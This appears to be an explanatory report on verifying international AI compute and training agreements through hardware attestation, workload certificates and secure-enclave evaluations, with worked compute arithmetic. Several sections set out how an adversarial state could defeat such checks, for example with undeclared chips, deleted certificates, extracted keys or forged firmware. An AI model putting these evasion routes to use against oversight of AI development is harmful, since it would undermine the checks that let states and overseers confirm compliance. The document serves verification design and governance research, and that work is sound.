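# Cryptographic tools for verifying compliance with AI compute and training agreements

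## What would be verified, and against whom

Verification is how states get evidence that others are keeping the rules they have accepted. Much of the practice was developed in nuclear arms control, and applying it to artificial intelligence is newer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI verification as determining whether countries and their AI systems comply with treaty obligations, and its proposals concern military machines such as drones. Other researchers focus on an earlier stage, the development of *frontier* models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers *train* these models by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months to fit the model to data.

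If states agreed to cap the largest training runs, or to report them to one another, each would want proof that the others were complying, but none would want to reveal its models, its data or the locations of its data centres. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have proposed several ways to prove compliance without these disclosures. Each scheme has a *prover*, the party that claims to be complying (here a state, or a company under its authority), and a *verifier*, the party that checks the claim (another state or an international body). In a treaty between two powers, each state would be both prover and verifier.

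Most proposals start from computing power, or *compute*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical objects that take up buildings. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the cooperation of few firms. The case is weaker on how well compute indicates what a model can do.

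### Three kinds of claim

An agreement that called only for "responsible" AI would leave a verifier with nothing to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how such goals can become checkable claims. Three kinds of claim matter most for compute and training.

The simplest claim to verify is that specific chips are at a declared site. For example, a state might declare that a site holds 100,000 AI chips and list their serial numbers. Inspectors can then visit and count the chips, much as they would in classical arms control. But chips are much smaller than missiles and so easier to hide, and a correct list for one building doesn't show whether there are undeclared chips in the building next door.

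The claim that *no training run exceeded a set amount of computing* is harder to verify because it is negative and concerns the past. A chip used for a forbidden run looks the same afterwards as one used for weather forecasting. The verifier therefore needs a record of what the chips did and a reason to believe it.

Another claim to verify is *this model passed this evaluation before use*. An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, for example whether it gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The claim specifies a model, a test and an order of events, and a prover could cheat on any of them, most simply by testing one model and releasing another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their own developers, and that methods for looking inside a model are not yet good enough to convince an outsider.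 So the verifier can hope to confirm that the developer followed the agreed procedure, but that would not establish that the model is safe.

### The arithmetic of a compute limit

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out while a model trains. Take a limit of 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips never sustain their rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assume they manage 35% of it. Then:

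100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

A count of chips alone can't establish whether the prover complied. By the same calculation, this cluster can carry out about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for eleven runs at the limit. A verifier who knows only that the chips exist knows that the prover could have broken the rule eleven times, but not whether it did. A prover could also reach the limit in about 331 days with 10,000 hidden chips, a tenth of the cluster.

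The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. If the prover's engineers got 50% out of the chips instead of 35%, the run would take 23 days. Chips work faster in lower-precision number formats, so the parties have to agree on which operations count. The treaty also has to define a "run", because cryptography can't settle that question. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and trains the same model with another 6 × 10^25 some months later, the two stages together exceed the limit, but neither does on its own.

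### Hash, commitment, signature, soundness

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. CSET proposes that inspectors record the hash of a weapon system's approved software, so that on a later visit they can tell whether anyone has changed the code.

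A *commitment* is a short value that the prover publishes so that it cannot change some data later. The value does not reveal the data. The prover usually makes a commitment by adding a long random string to the data and hashing the two together. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the data and the random string, and the verifier recomputes the hash to check that it matches. The random string matters when the data are easy to guess. If a prover hashed only the number of chips at a site, the verifier could hash every plausible number until one matched.

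A commitment helps the verifier because the prover must settle on its account before it knows which parts the verifier will check. It does not guarantee that the data is true, since a prover can commit to a false logbook.

A *digital signature* is a string that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that someone with the key signed exactly this message. The verifier must establish by other means whether the message is accurate and whether the key is still where it should be. This limitation matters in AI verification because many proposals put the secret key inside a chip located in the prover's own building.

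*Soundness* means that a false claim almost never passes the check as a whole. If a lying prover has an even chance of surviving each of the verifier's random challenges, it survives 20 independent challenges with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million, and 40 with a probability of about one in a trillion. Each extra challenge takes little work, so cryptographers can offer error rates that no human inspector could match. The guarantee covers only the stated claim, so a perfectly sound proof that run A used 9 × 10^25 operations gives the verifier no information about run B.

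Even a well-funded state would gain little by attacking the mathematics directly. Many standard cryptographic schemes aim to make the best known attack on ordinary computers take about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38, which is over a trillion times the 10^26 operations in the example above. Without a new mathematical discovery or a new kind of computer, a state that wants to cheat will target the key, the machine, or the list of things the verifier gets to see.

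### The verifier's dilemma

The verifier needs evidence about the things the prover most wants to protect. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can be worth billions and fit on a few disks. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and in a military programme they are state secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff" and finds it sharpest where even basic information, such as the location or capacity of a data centre, could reveal something of strategic value. A government might reasonably suspect that a foreign inspection device in its largest data centre was there to spy.

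The verifier has secrets too, including its test questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge. A prover who sees the questions in advance can also train the model to pass without removing the ability the test was meant to detect.

Older arms control handled this by limiting what inspectors could look at, but inspectors remember what they see. Harack argues that computation avoids this problem because both sides can read a program down to the last byte before it runs and confirm that it will output the agreed answer and keep nothing else. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this by running jointly inspected code on data that the parties kept private from each other. Harack sketches a stricter version for states, in which the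 prover's hardware would produce commitments as it works. The prover would later bring the data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides. There, the commitments would show whether the data was real, and an agreed program would check it against the rules.

The demonstration is decent evidence that the software side can work, but much weaker evidence about how it would work between rivals, since all the participants wanted it to succeed and none tried to break into the hardware.

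### The adversarial state

Smugglers and dishonest cloud customers are weaker opponents. Smugglers, who move chips past export controls and sell them, have to hide from customs officers, the police and often the chip's maker, and their buyers want working chips. If the trade becomes costly enough, they leave it. A dishonest cloud customer rents machines and lies about the job. The owner of the machines is a natural ally for the verifier, because it controls the building, knows who is paying and can cut the customer off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system that relies on these owners. Developers would notify a government or an international body before a very large run, and the companies that rent out compute would confirm the notice before granting access.

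An *adversarial state* is a prover willing to cheat, with physical control of its data centres, expert staff and a large budget. The cloud company, customs officers and police all answer to the prover's government, so the verifier cannot rely on their help. The state can close a building to foreigners and forbid its engineers to talk. Its laboratories can spend years taking chips apart, and can ruin a thousand to learn how to alter one. Protection for whistleblowers, which the Board lists among the ways to check AI developers, offers little assurance when the suspected government is the one granting it. A state can also send the work abroad, and the Board warns that renting data centre capacity in another jurisdiction could defeat checks that depend on tracing or locating chips.

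Commercial security products were not designed to stop great powers. The demonstration by OpenMined and its partners belongs to a family of techniques that includes *confidential computing*, chip features that shield a computation from whoever operates the machine. Harack thinks these techniques are probably good enough for commercial models, but writes that if the United States or China tried hard to break the current versions, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them".

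Experts disagree about how much better purpose-built hardware could do. The Board reports that expert estimates for hardware checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. This range suggests that the experts disagree more about what a state can do to a chip in its possession than about engineering costs.

Verification also depends on who makes the chips. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there have been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, as China builds up its own chips. If that continues, a scheme that relies on secrets built into American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's compute. Chinese officials also have no more reason to trust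 a key installed by an American firm than American officials have to trust one installed by a Chinese firm. The Board proposes that several countries audit the hardware and software together, to build confidence that neither contains a backdoor.

### What a finding of compliance assumes

Put the claims, the tools and the opponent together, and a verdict that a state has complied turns out to need four premises:

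1. The evidence comes from the device or the run that it names.
2. The evidence describes truthfully what was done.
3. The evidence covers all the relevant compute.
4. The verifier has measured the thing that the parties meant to limit.

This division doesn't come from any treaty or standard, but it helps show where a given method is useful. Suppose a state declares one site of 100,000 chips and reports that its largest run of the year used 6 × 10^25 operations. Premise 1 fails if the signed statements backing the report come from other machines. Premise 2 fails if the right chips sign a log that leaves out half the work. Premise 3 fails if every line of the report is accurate but 10,000 chips in another province spend eleven months on a run at the limit. Those chips and their run are *undeclared compute*, meaning chips or computing work that the prover has not reported. Premise 4 fails if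 the state does everything it said but still builds the kind of model the treaty was supposed to prevent, because its researchers found a way to build it with less computation.

Cryptography can provide strong evidence of where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it since. With the right hardware, it can also help show that a log is true. It helps far less with the last two premises, because a chip unknown to the verifier provides no signed records, and scientists and treaty drafters have to choose what to measure. Better proofs can therefore only help so much, since all four premises have to hold and confidence in the verdict cannot exceed confidence in the weakest of them. A verifier who is 99.9999% sure of a proof but 70% sure that there is no hidden site can be at most 70% sure that the state complied.

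Showing a breach is easier, because one authentic record of a run above the limit is enough. The verifier doesn't need to know about any other chip in the country.

### What exists in December 2026

No binding treaty limits large training runs or obliges states to report them to one another, so nobody has yet tried these methods on a state that had agreed to such a rule. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask for a slowdown now. On 9 November, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies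 and four non-profit organisations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Those two governments are talking, but nothing they have announced provides for verification. In September they set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,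 2026). By Bessent's account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the summit that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

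## Hardware attestation: signed statements from a chip

*Attestation* is a statement about a device's identity and the software it is running, signed with a secret key inside the device's chip. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented server has the protections its owner advertises before they send it private data. For a treaty, attestation can help establish the origin of the evidence and its truth, the first two premises behind a finding of compliance. Both uses depend on the chip's *root of trust*, the secret key and startup code built into it.

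### How a chip produces a signed report

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered attestation since the H100 generation. A full check has to cover both the GPU and the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, which runs the operating system and sends the GPU its work. Nvidia publishes overviews of the system but keeps most of it closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the procedure in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 in a server with AMD processors.

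At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret key into each chip, using fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the key. Nvidia also issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

When the chip powers on, it starts in stages. The first code sits in read-only memory. It checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of *firmware*, the low-level software that runs the chip, and that piece checks the one after it. Refusing to run unsigned code is *secure boot*. The chip also hashes the pieces as they load, which engineers call *measurement*. A standard way to record a series of measurements is to fold each one into a single running value:

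m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next piece))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value, and later code cannot restore the correct value without finding an input that produces a chosen hash. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with the hashes of certain firmware to make the *attestation key*, which it uses to sign its reports. A chip that started with different firmware would therefore have a different key.

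The verifier sends a *nonce*, a long random number that it has never used before, and the chip has to include it in its signed answer. Without the nonce, a prover could save a good report in January, change the software, and send the same report again in June.

Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the firmware and of the driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU. To check the report's signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The first holds the public half of the attestation key and is signed with the chip's fused key. The second identifies the chip and is signed by an Nvidia authority. Two more lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a dishonest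 server could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those firmware and driver versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

Intel's version for processors, TDX, runs the customer's software in a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read or alter it. The processor hashes the machine's starting image and, on request, produces a *quote*, a signed statement containing that hash and a small field that the software inside can fill with its own data. AMD's SEV-SNP does much the same. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA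 Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks an Intel quote and an Nvidia report together. The GPU releases the session keys only after this check passes, and the hardware also encrypts traffic between GPUs.

### Genuine chip, known software, actual workload

The procedure above supports narrower claims than the phrase "attesting a training run", which people often use for it, suggests. Each broader claim needs more evidence.

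| Claim | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | A key that has never left the chip, the maker's certificate, a fresh nonce | What software the chip is running |
| This software started | All of that, plus a hash of each start-up stage and a trusted list of correct hashes | What the software did afterwards |
| This workload ran | All of that, plus trusted software that hashes the job's inputs and outputs and ties them to the signed report | Whether other workloads ran too |

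Even the modest claim in the top row holds only if the key stays secret and the signature algorithm remains unbroken for as long as the chip is in use. A machine's owner who extracted the key could sign any statement.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in an attestation result, including the nonce, the hardware model, the device's identifier, whether secure boot is on, the debugging status, and whether the firmware versions match NVIDIA's list. These fields describe the device and its firmware, so a GPU could pass every check while training a model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle.

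A verifier also can't tell from a hash of the starting software how large a training run will be. An approved software image might contain PyTorch, a common toolkit for training models, and the same copy can run a training job of 10^22 operations or 10^27. The size depends on the script and data that the program reads after it starts.

### PAL\*M: tying a model to its training

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reached the bottom row of the table on a small scale. It runs a job inside an Intel confidential virtual machine with an H100 attached. Code in that machine hashes the inputs as the job reads them and the outputs as the job produces them. For a training run, the inputs are the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, and the output is the finished model. The code then places the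 hashes, the operation's name and the challenge in the free field of the Intel quote, along with the evidence from the GPU. Anyone who accepts the quote has evidence that this model came from that procedure on that data, without needing to see the model, the procedure or the data.

The dataset was the awkward part. Large text collections don't fit in protected memory, so the data stays on a disk that the server's operator could alter in the middle of a run. Training also reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the sequence would come out differently each time. PAL\*M therefore turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, modulo a 2048-bit prime:

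h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n)

The product is the same no matter what order the records are read in. The code combines each record with its position in the dataset, so an operator who served record 7 in place of record 12 would change the product.

The slowdown depends on where the data sits and how heavy the job is. The figures below give the extra time as a share of total running time, compared with the same job on a machine that already had Intel's protection switched on, so they exclude the slowdown from that protection.

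| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing those models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |

Hashing a record from disk takes around 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds regardless of how the job uses it, so the relative overhead is negligible for heavy computations but can be very large for light ones. With the largest model, attestation increased the time for a single answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, but added only about half a minute to a 50-prompt session that would have taken nearly four minutes. Frontier training is among the heaviest computing workloads, so these results are encouraging for a treaty.

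The GPT-2 run was small, taking about seven hours on one H100 GPU. Even if the GPU had run at its full rated speed throughout, it would have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, one four-millionth of a 10^26 limit. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines, which all frontier models require, to future work.

They also assume that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and they exclude physical attacks on it. Under those assumptions, they checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on exchanges of messages. The check is good evidence that nobody can forge or replay a quote by tampering with the messages, but it can't show that the chips themselves are sound.

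### WarpGuard: following a program as it runs

Even if a program has the right hash, an intruder who exploits a memory error can make it do things its developers never intended. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Nvidia and the universities of Oxford and Southampton, addresses this with *control-flow attestation*. Before the run, the verifier maps every legitimate jump between the program's blocks of instructions. During the run, trusted software on the device logs which blocks the program enters, and the verifier checks the log against the map.

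GPUs complicate this in two ways. They run thousands of threads at once, so a log for each thread would be enormous. WarpGuard makes one entry for each *warp*, a group of 32 threads that move in step, and makes separate entries when the group splits. GPU programs, called *kernels*, also start only when a program on the main processor launches them. An attacker could have the processor launch a different but legitimate kernel, and neither the processor's log nor the GPU's log would look wrong by itself. At every launch, WarpGuard therefore records the kernel's hash, the number of threads, and the exact place in the processor's program that made the call.

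The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics board with 8 GB of memory. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that diverts a GPU kernel's execution. The normal run passed, and the verifier flagged the diverted run at its first illegitimate jump. They argued, but did not test, that the launch records would expose a swapped kernel. The prototype only prints those records for a person to compare, and it collects the main processor's log without checking it.

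It was also slow. The full log made programs in a standard GPU test suite between 2.4 and 128 times slower, with a mean of 39. Logging only the entry to each function made eight image-processing models between 1.9 and 6.9 times slower. Even a 1.9-fold slowdown would stretch a 33-day training run to about two months. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. Special hardware in some processors can trace programs while slowing them by less than 5%, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

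For a treaty, WarpGuard's trust assumptions are a bigger obstacle than its speed. It trusts the operating system, the drivers, Nvidia's CUDA software and the logging agent, because it is meant to defend an honest operator against an intruder. An adversarial state would itself be the operator, so it would control all the trusted software and could alter the logger. The method also can't yet handle kernels that a toolkit compiles during the run, as PyTorch sometimes does. WarpGuard does show how much a verifier would have to observe to establish what a GPU did, rather than just what someone loaded onto it.

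### Certificates for every job

PAL\*M and WarpGuard cover only jobs that somebody chose to attest. Verifying a limit on training also requires a record of the jobs that nobody wanted to attest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, outlines how chips might produce such a record. Nobody has built the full scheme, although a limited version exists as open-source software.

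In one proposed design, secure boot ensures that every AI chip and processor in a cluster runs approved system software. When the prover loads a job, it must declare whether the job is training or *inference* (using a finished model), and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights and data. The system software can check this declaration against the code and data that move through the chips, or it can sign a log for the verifier to check later under confidential computing. Either way, the result is a *workload certificate*, a signed record of how the chips produced a given model or output.

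Checking the declaration is the hard part. A prover could disguise a forbidden model's weights as innocent-looking output, so the system software can't simply treat the cluster's final output as the trained model. It has to monitor activity inside the cluster, for instance whether the chips keep pooling their updates to the weights, as they do in training. Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems how to identify the code, model and data when the prover is trying to obscure them.

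Then there are the missing certificates. A prover could produce an honest certificate for every permitted job and delete the one that matters. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies and would combine them:

- Each chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change, and signs the count on request.
- Each certificate records the chip-hours that the job used, and the verifier checks that the certificates add up to all the time the chips were available.
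- Chips lose some of their functions unless they regularly hand over their certificates and receive a confirmation.

A prover could add a few unmonitored chips to a monitored cluster and use them for unrecorded work, so the monitored chips would have to check that their neighbours run the same software. Attestation also shows the software's state only at the moment of the challenge, so the verifier needs evidence that nobody replaced the software between challenges. Such evidence could come from a counter that advances whenever the chip runs unapproved firmware, or from challenges at random times.

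### What a report of "no training above the limit" would contain

Take the cluster of 100,000 GPUs from the earlier calculation, running at 35% of their rated speed, and the same limit of 10^26 operations. At the end of the year the state hands over a signed file and claims that the site did no training above the limit. To support the claim, the file would need at least:

1. a fresh attestation from each of the 100,000 GPUs and from the processors that drive them, with identifiers that match the declared list;
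2. evidence that the approved logging software was running all year, and not only on the day of the check;
3. a certificate for every job, with its type, the chips that took part and the chip-hours used;
4. for every training job, a hash of the weights at the start and another at the end;
5. a signed count of certificates from each chip;
6. evidence that the jobs labelled as something other than training were not training.

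The site has 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 876 million chip-hours in the year, and a run at the limit uses about 79 million of them. Suppose the certificates show two training jobs, each of 6 × 10^25 operations and 47.6 million chip-hours, plus 600 million chip-hours of answering users' requests and 100 million of idle time and repairs.

Each training job is under the limit. But if the hash of the weights at the end of one job matches the hash at the start of the other, the prover trained the same model in two stages, and the treaty has to define whether those stages count as one run. Without item 4, the verifier would not know that the jobs were linked. PAL\*M supports this check because a verifier can chain its attestations, matching the output of one operation with the input of the next.

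The certificates also add up to 795 million chip-hours, leaving 81 million unexplained, which is enough for one hidden run at the limit if the chips average 35% of their rated speed. To be safe, the verifier would have to assume that a cheating prover does better than that. At full rated speed, a run at the limit takes only 28 million chip-hours, so the records would have to account for about 97% of the year's chip-hours. An honest operator with sloppy records could easily fail that test. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might run its chips faster than their rated clock speed, in which case even perfect records of time would understate the work.

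Some of the tools for attesting a whole cluster exist. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the company's newer network cards and for the switches that link its GPUs. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a commercial system from Confidential.ai in which an attested central service checks each machine before admitting it, and machines run only software on a signed list. That covers much of item 1 and helps with item 2. But C8s requires trusting the chip makers and the party that physically hosts the machines, and under a treaty the host is the party being checked.

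No commercial product comes close to providing item 6. Even a file with all six items would be evidence only about the chips on the list.

### Trust in the chip maker

The verifier relies on the company that made the chip at nearly every step. Nvidia issues the certificates that identify its GPUs, signs the firmware they run, publishes the hashes that count as correct, and tells verifiers whether a certificate is still valid. It also offers a remote service, used by Chantasantitam and colleagues, that does the whole GPU check for the customer. This arrangement is sensible for a hospital renting GPUs, because the hospital is worried about the cloud company, and Nvidia has no stake in the matter.

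Trust in hardware attestation breaks down between the United States and China, for reasons that differ between the verifier and the party being inspected. Chinese inspectors checking chips in an American data centre would worry about forgery. With Nvidia's help, or with its keys, a US agency could create certificates for chips that do not exist, or sign firmware that reports the correct hashes while doing something else, and the signatures would still be valid. American inspectors would have the same worry about chips from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing.

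When China is the prover and its data centres use American chips, the worry is that the chips could be used for spying or sabotage. This worry led to a public dispute on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted explanations and proof materials. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It gave no technical finding about the H20.

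Nvidia denied it at once. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that such features would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and this access undermined users' confidence.

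The lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check the location of exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out that a location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because it can use the identity key that the chips already hold for attestation. That is technically right, but it gives little reassurance to a government that can't look inside the chip, since the same key serves for both location checks and attestation, and the same company controls the firmware around it.

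In November 2026, a US congressman said Nvidia representatives had admitted to him in closed talks that the company can track its AI chips, contrary to its public stance (קאהאן, 2026, *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*). At the end of the month, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must run Fleet Intelligence, its system for confirming the identity and location of chips, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*). In 2025, Nvidia had defended location software as optional and under the user's control, a defense that does not apply to software it requires. These events are not evidence of a hidden off switch, but they give Chinese officials a reason to discount Nvidia's assurances about what its chips can do.

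### Replies to the objection

One answer is for both sides to inspect the design. The maker would disclose the design of at least the security parts of the chip, and inspectors would check that the finished chips match it. They can pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. Chip companies already strip and scan chips to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies in parallel and scanning only the security module. The inspectors must also check that the disclosed design contains no backdoor. The work is slow and expensive, and it requires the maker to reveal trade secrets, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading chip designs already.

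Open firmware would let both sides read the code that does the measuring. Open-source designs for roots of trust exist, but inspectors would have to confirm that the open part really controls the chip and is not a decoy. Because firmware helps measure firmware, malicious firmware could also hide itself, so someone would have to scan the memory that holds the first code the chip runs. Higher-level code is easier to check. Linux has millions of lines of code, but some *hypervisors*, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

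Even with openness, the parties must decide who holds the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the maker's authority to sign firmware and giving it to a chosen verifier. To compile the list of correct hashes, the two sides could run a compliant start-up together on hardware that keeps the prover's code private, and record the resulting hashes.

Another proposal is to use two independent roots of trust and accept a report only if both sign it. Gu and colleagues describe something similar on some H100 systems, where a separate controller from the American company Microchip checks the GPU's start-up firmware and the GPU's own read-only code checks it again. Beijing would not consider two American companies independent, so a treaty version would need one root from each side, and a forger would have to defeat both. But the roots would still depend on the rest of the chip for the information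 they sign, so if the chip gave both the same false measurement, both would sign it. A second root also wouldn't reassure a prover who fears spying, because it puts another foreign device in its data centre.

All of these replies work better for chips that haven't been made yet. Manufacturers often burn the first code a chip runs into it permanently, so a flaw in that code can't be patched. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Without a major effort of that kind, they expect that features built into AI chips will probably have flaws that a determined prover can exploit. They think the effort may be feasible over a longer period, while states rely on other ways of checking at first.

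## Secure enclaves and physical possession of the machine

Attestation lets a verifier check which software a machine started. A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, adds privacy while that software runs by isolating it in hardware, so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter the enclave's contents. Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines are enclaves, and an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU's memory. Two parties that distrust each other can load their secrets into an enclave, run a program that both have approved, and learn only its output.

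In a treaty, this would be most useful for verifying that a model passed an evaluation before use, where both sides have secrets to protect. Test questions leak even when nobody intends harm. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked test questions. Many schemes for outside testing still protect only the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, criticises one proposal under which the model's owner would read and approve all of the auditor's code.

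### A confidential evaluation from start to finish

Trask and colleagues work at Google, OpenMined and several organisations that test AI. They ran what they believe was the first evaluation of a commercial frontier model on another organisation's private benchmark that kept each secret from the other's owner. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The questions came from a part of the industry consortium MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. The enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. The nonprofit AVERI acted as the evaluator. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

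The procedure goes as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave with a cut-down operating system, which has no screen, keyboard or remote login, and PySyft, OpenMined's program for managing the exchange. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and compares the hashes in it with the ones it expects. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hashes, so neither party has to take the other's word for the correct values.
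3. The report includes a public key that the enclave made when it started. Each party uses this key to open an encrypted channel that ends inside that particular enclave.
4. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
5. Each party reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

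Step 5 is awkward because the code can hold trade secrets too. Each party can therefore black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list. These functions do arithmetic inside the machine and can't send anything out of it, so the hidden code can't leak the questions. To limit what the test itself can extract from the prover, Baker and colleagues suggest that the program output very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", and that it let the verifier's test run the model but not read individual weights.

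A treaty would also need the signed result to include a hash of the weights. The verifier could then check that the tested model was the one produced by the declared training run, as PAL\*M does by chaining its attestations. The enclave still couldn't show which model the prover later deployed.

The pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Gemini's code relies on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system builds exactly, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google also owned the model and hosted the machine, and its own services signed and checked the attestation report. That is tolerable when the worst outcome is a spoiled benchmark, but a state testing its own model in its own data centre would have all the same roles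 and a much stronger motive to cheat.

The pilot is still a large step beyond the earlier one by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which tested the small public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the earlier run took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. Trask and colleagues now find legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. They have not yet tried a model that needs many machines, as the largest models do.

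### The encrypted path between processor and GPU

During the test, questions and weights have to travel from the processor to the GPU over a connection that the operator could tap. The GPU can't read them directly from the enclave's memory, because the processor encrypts that memory with a key the GPU doesn't have.

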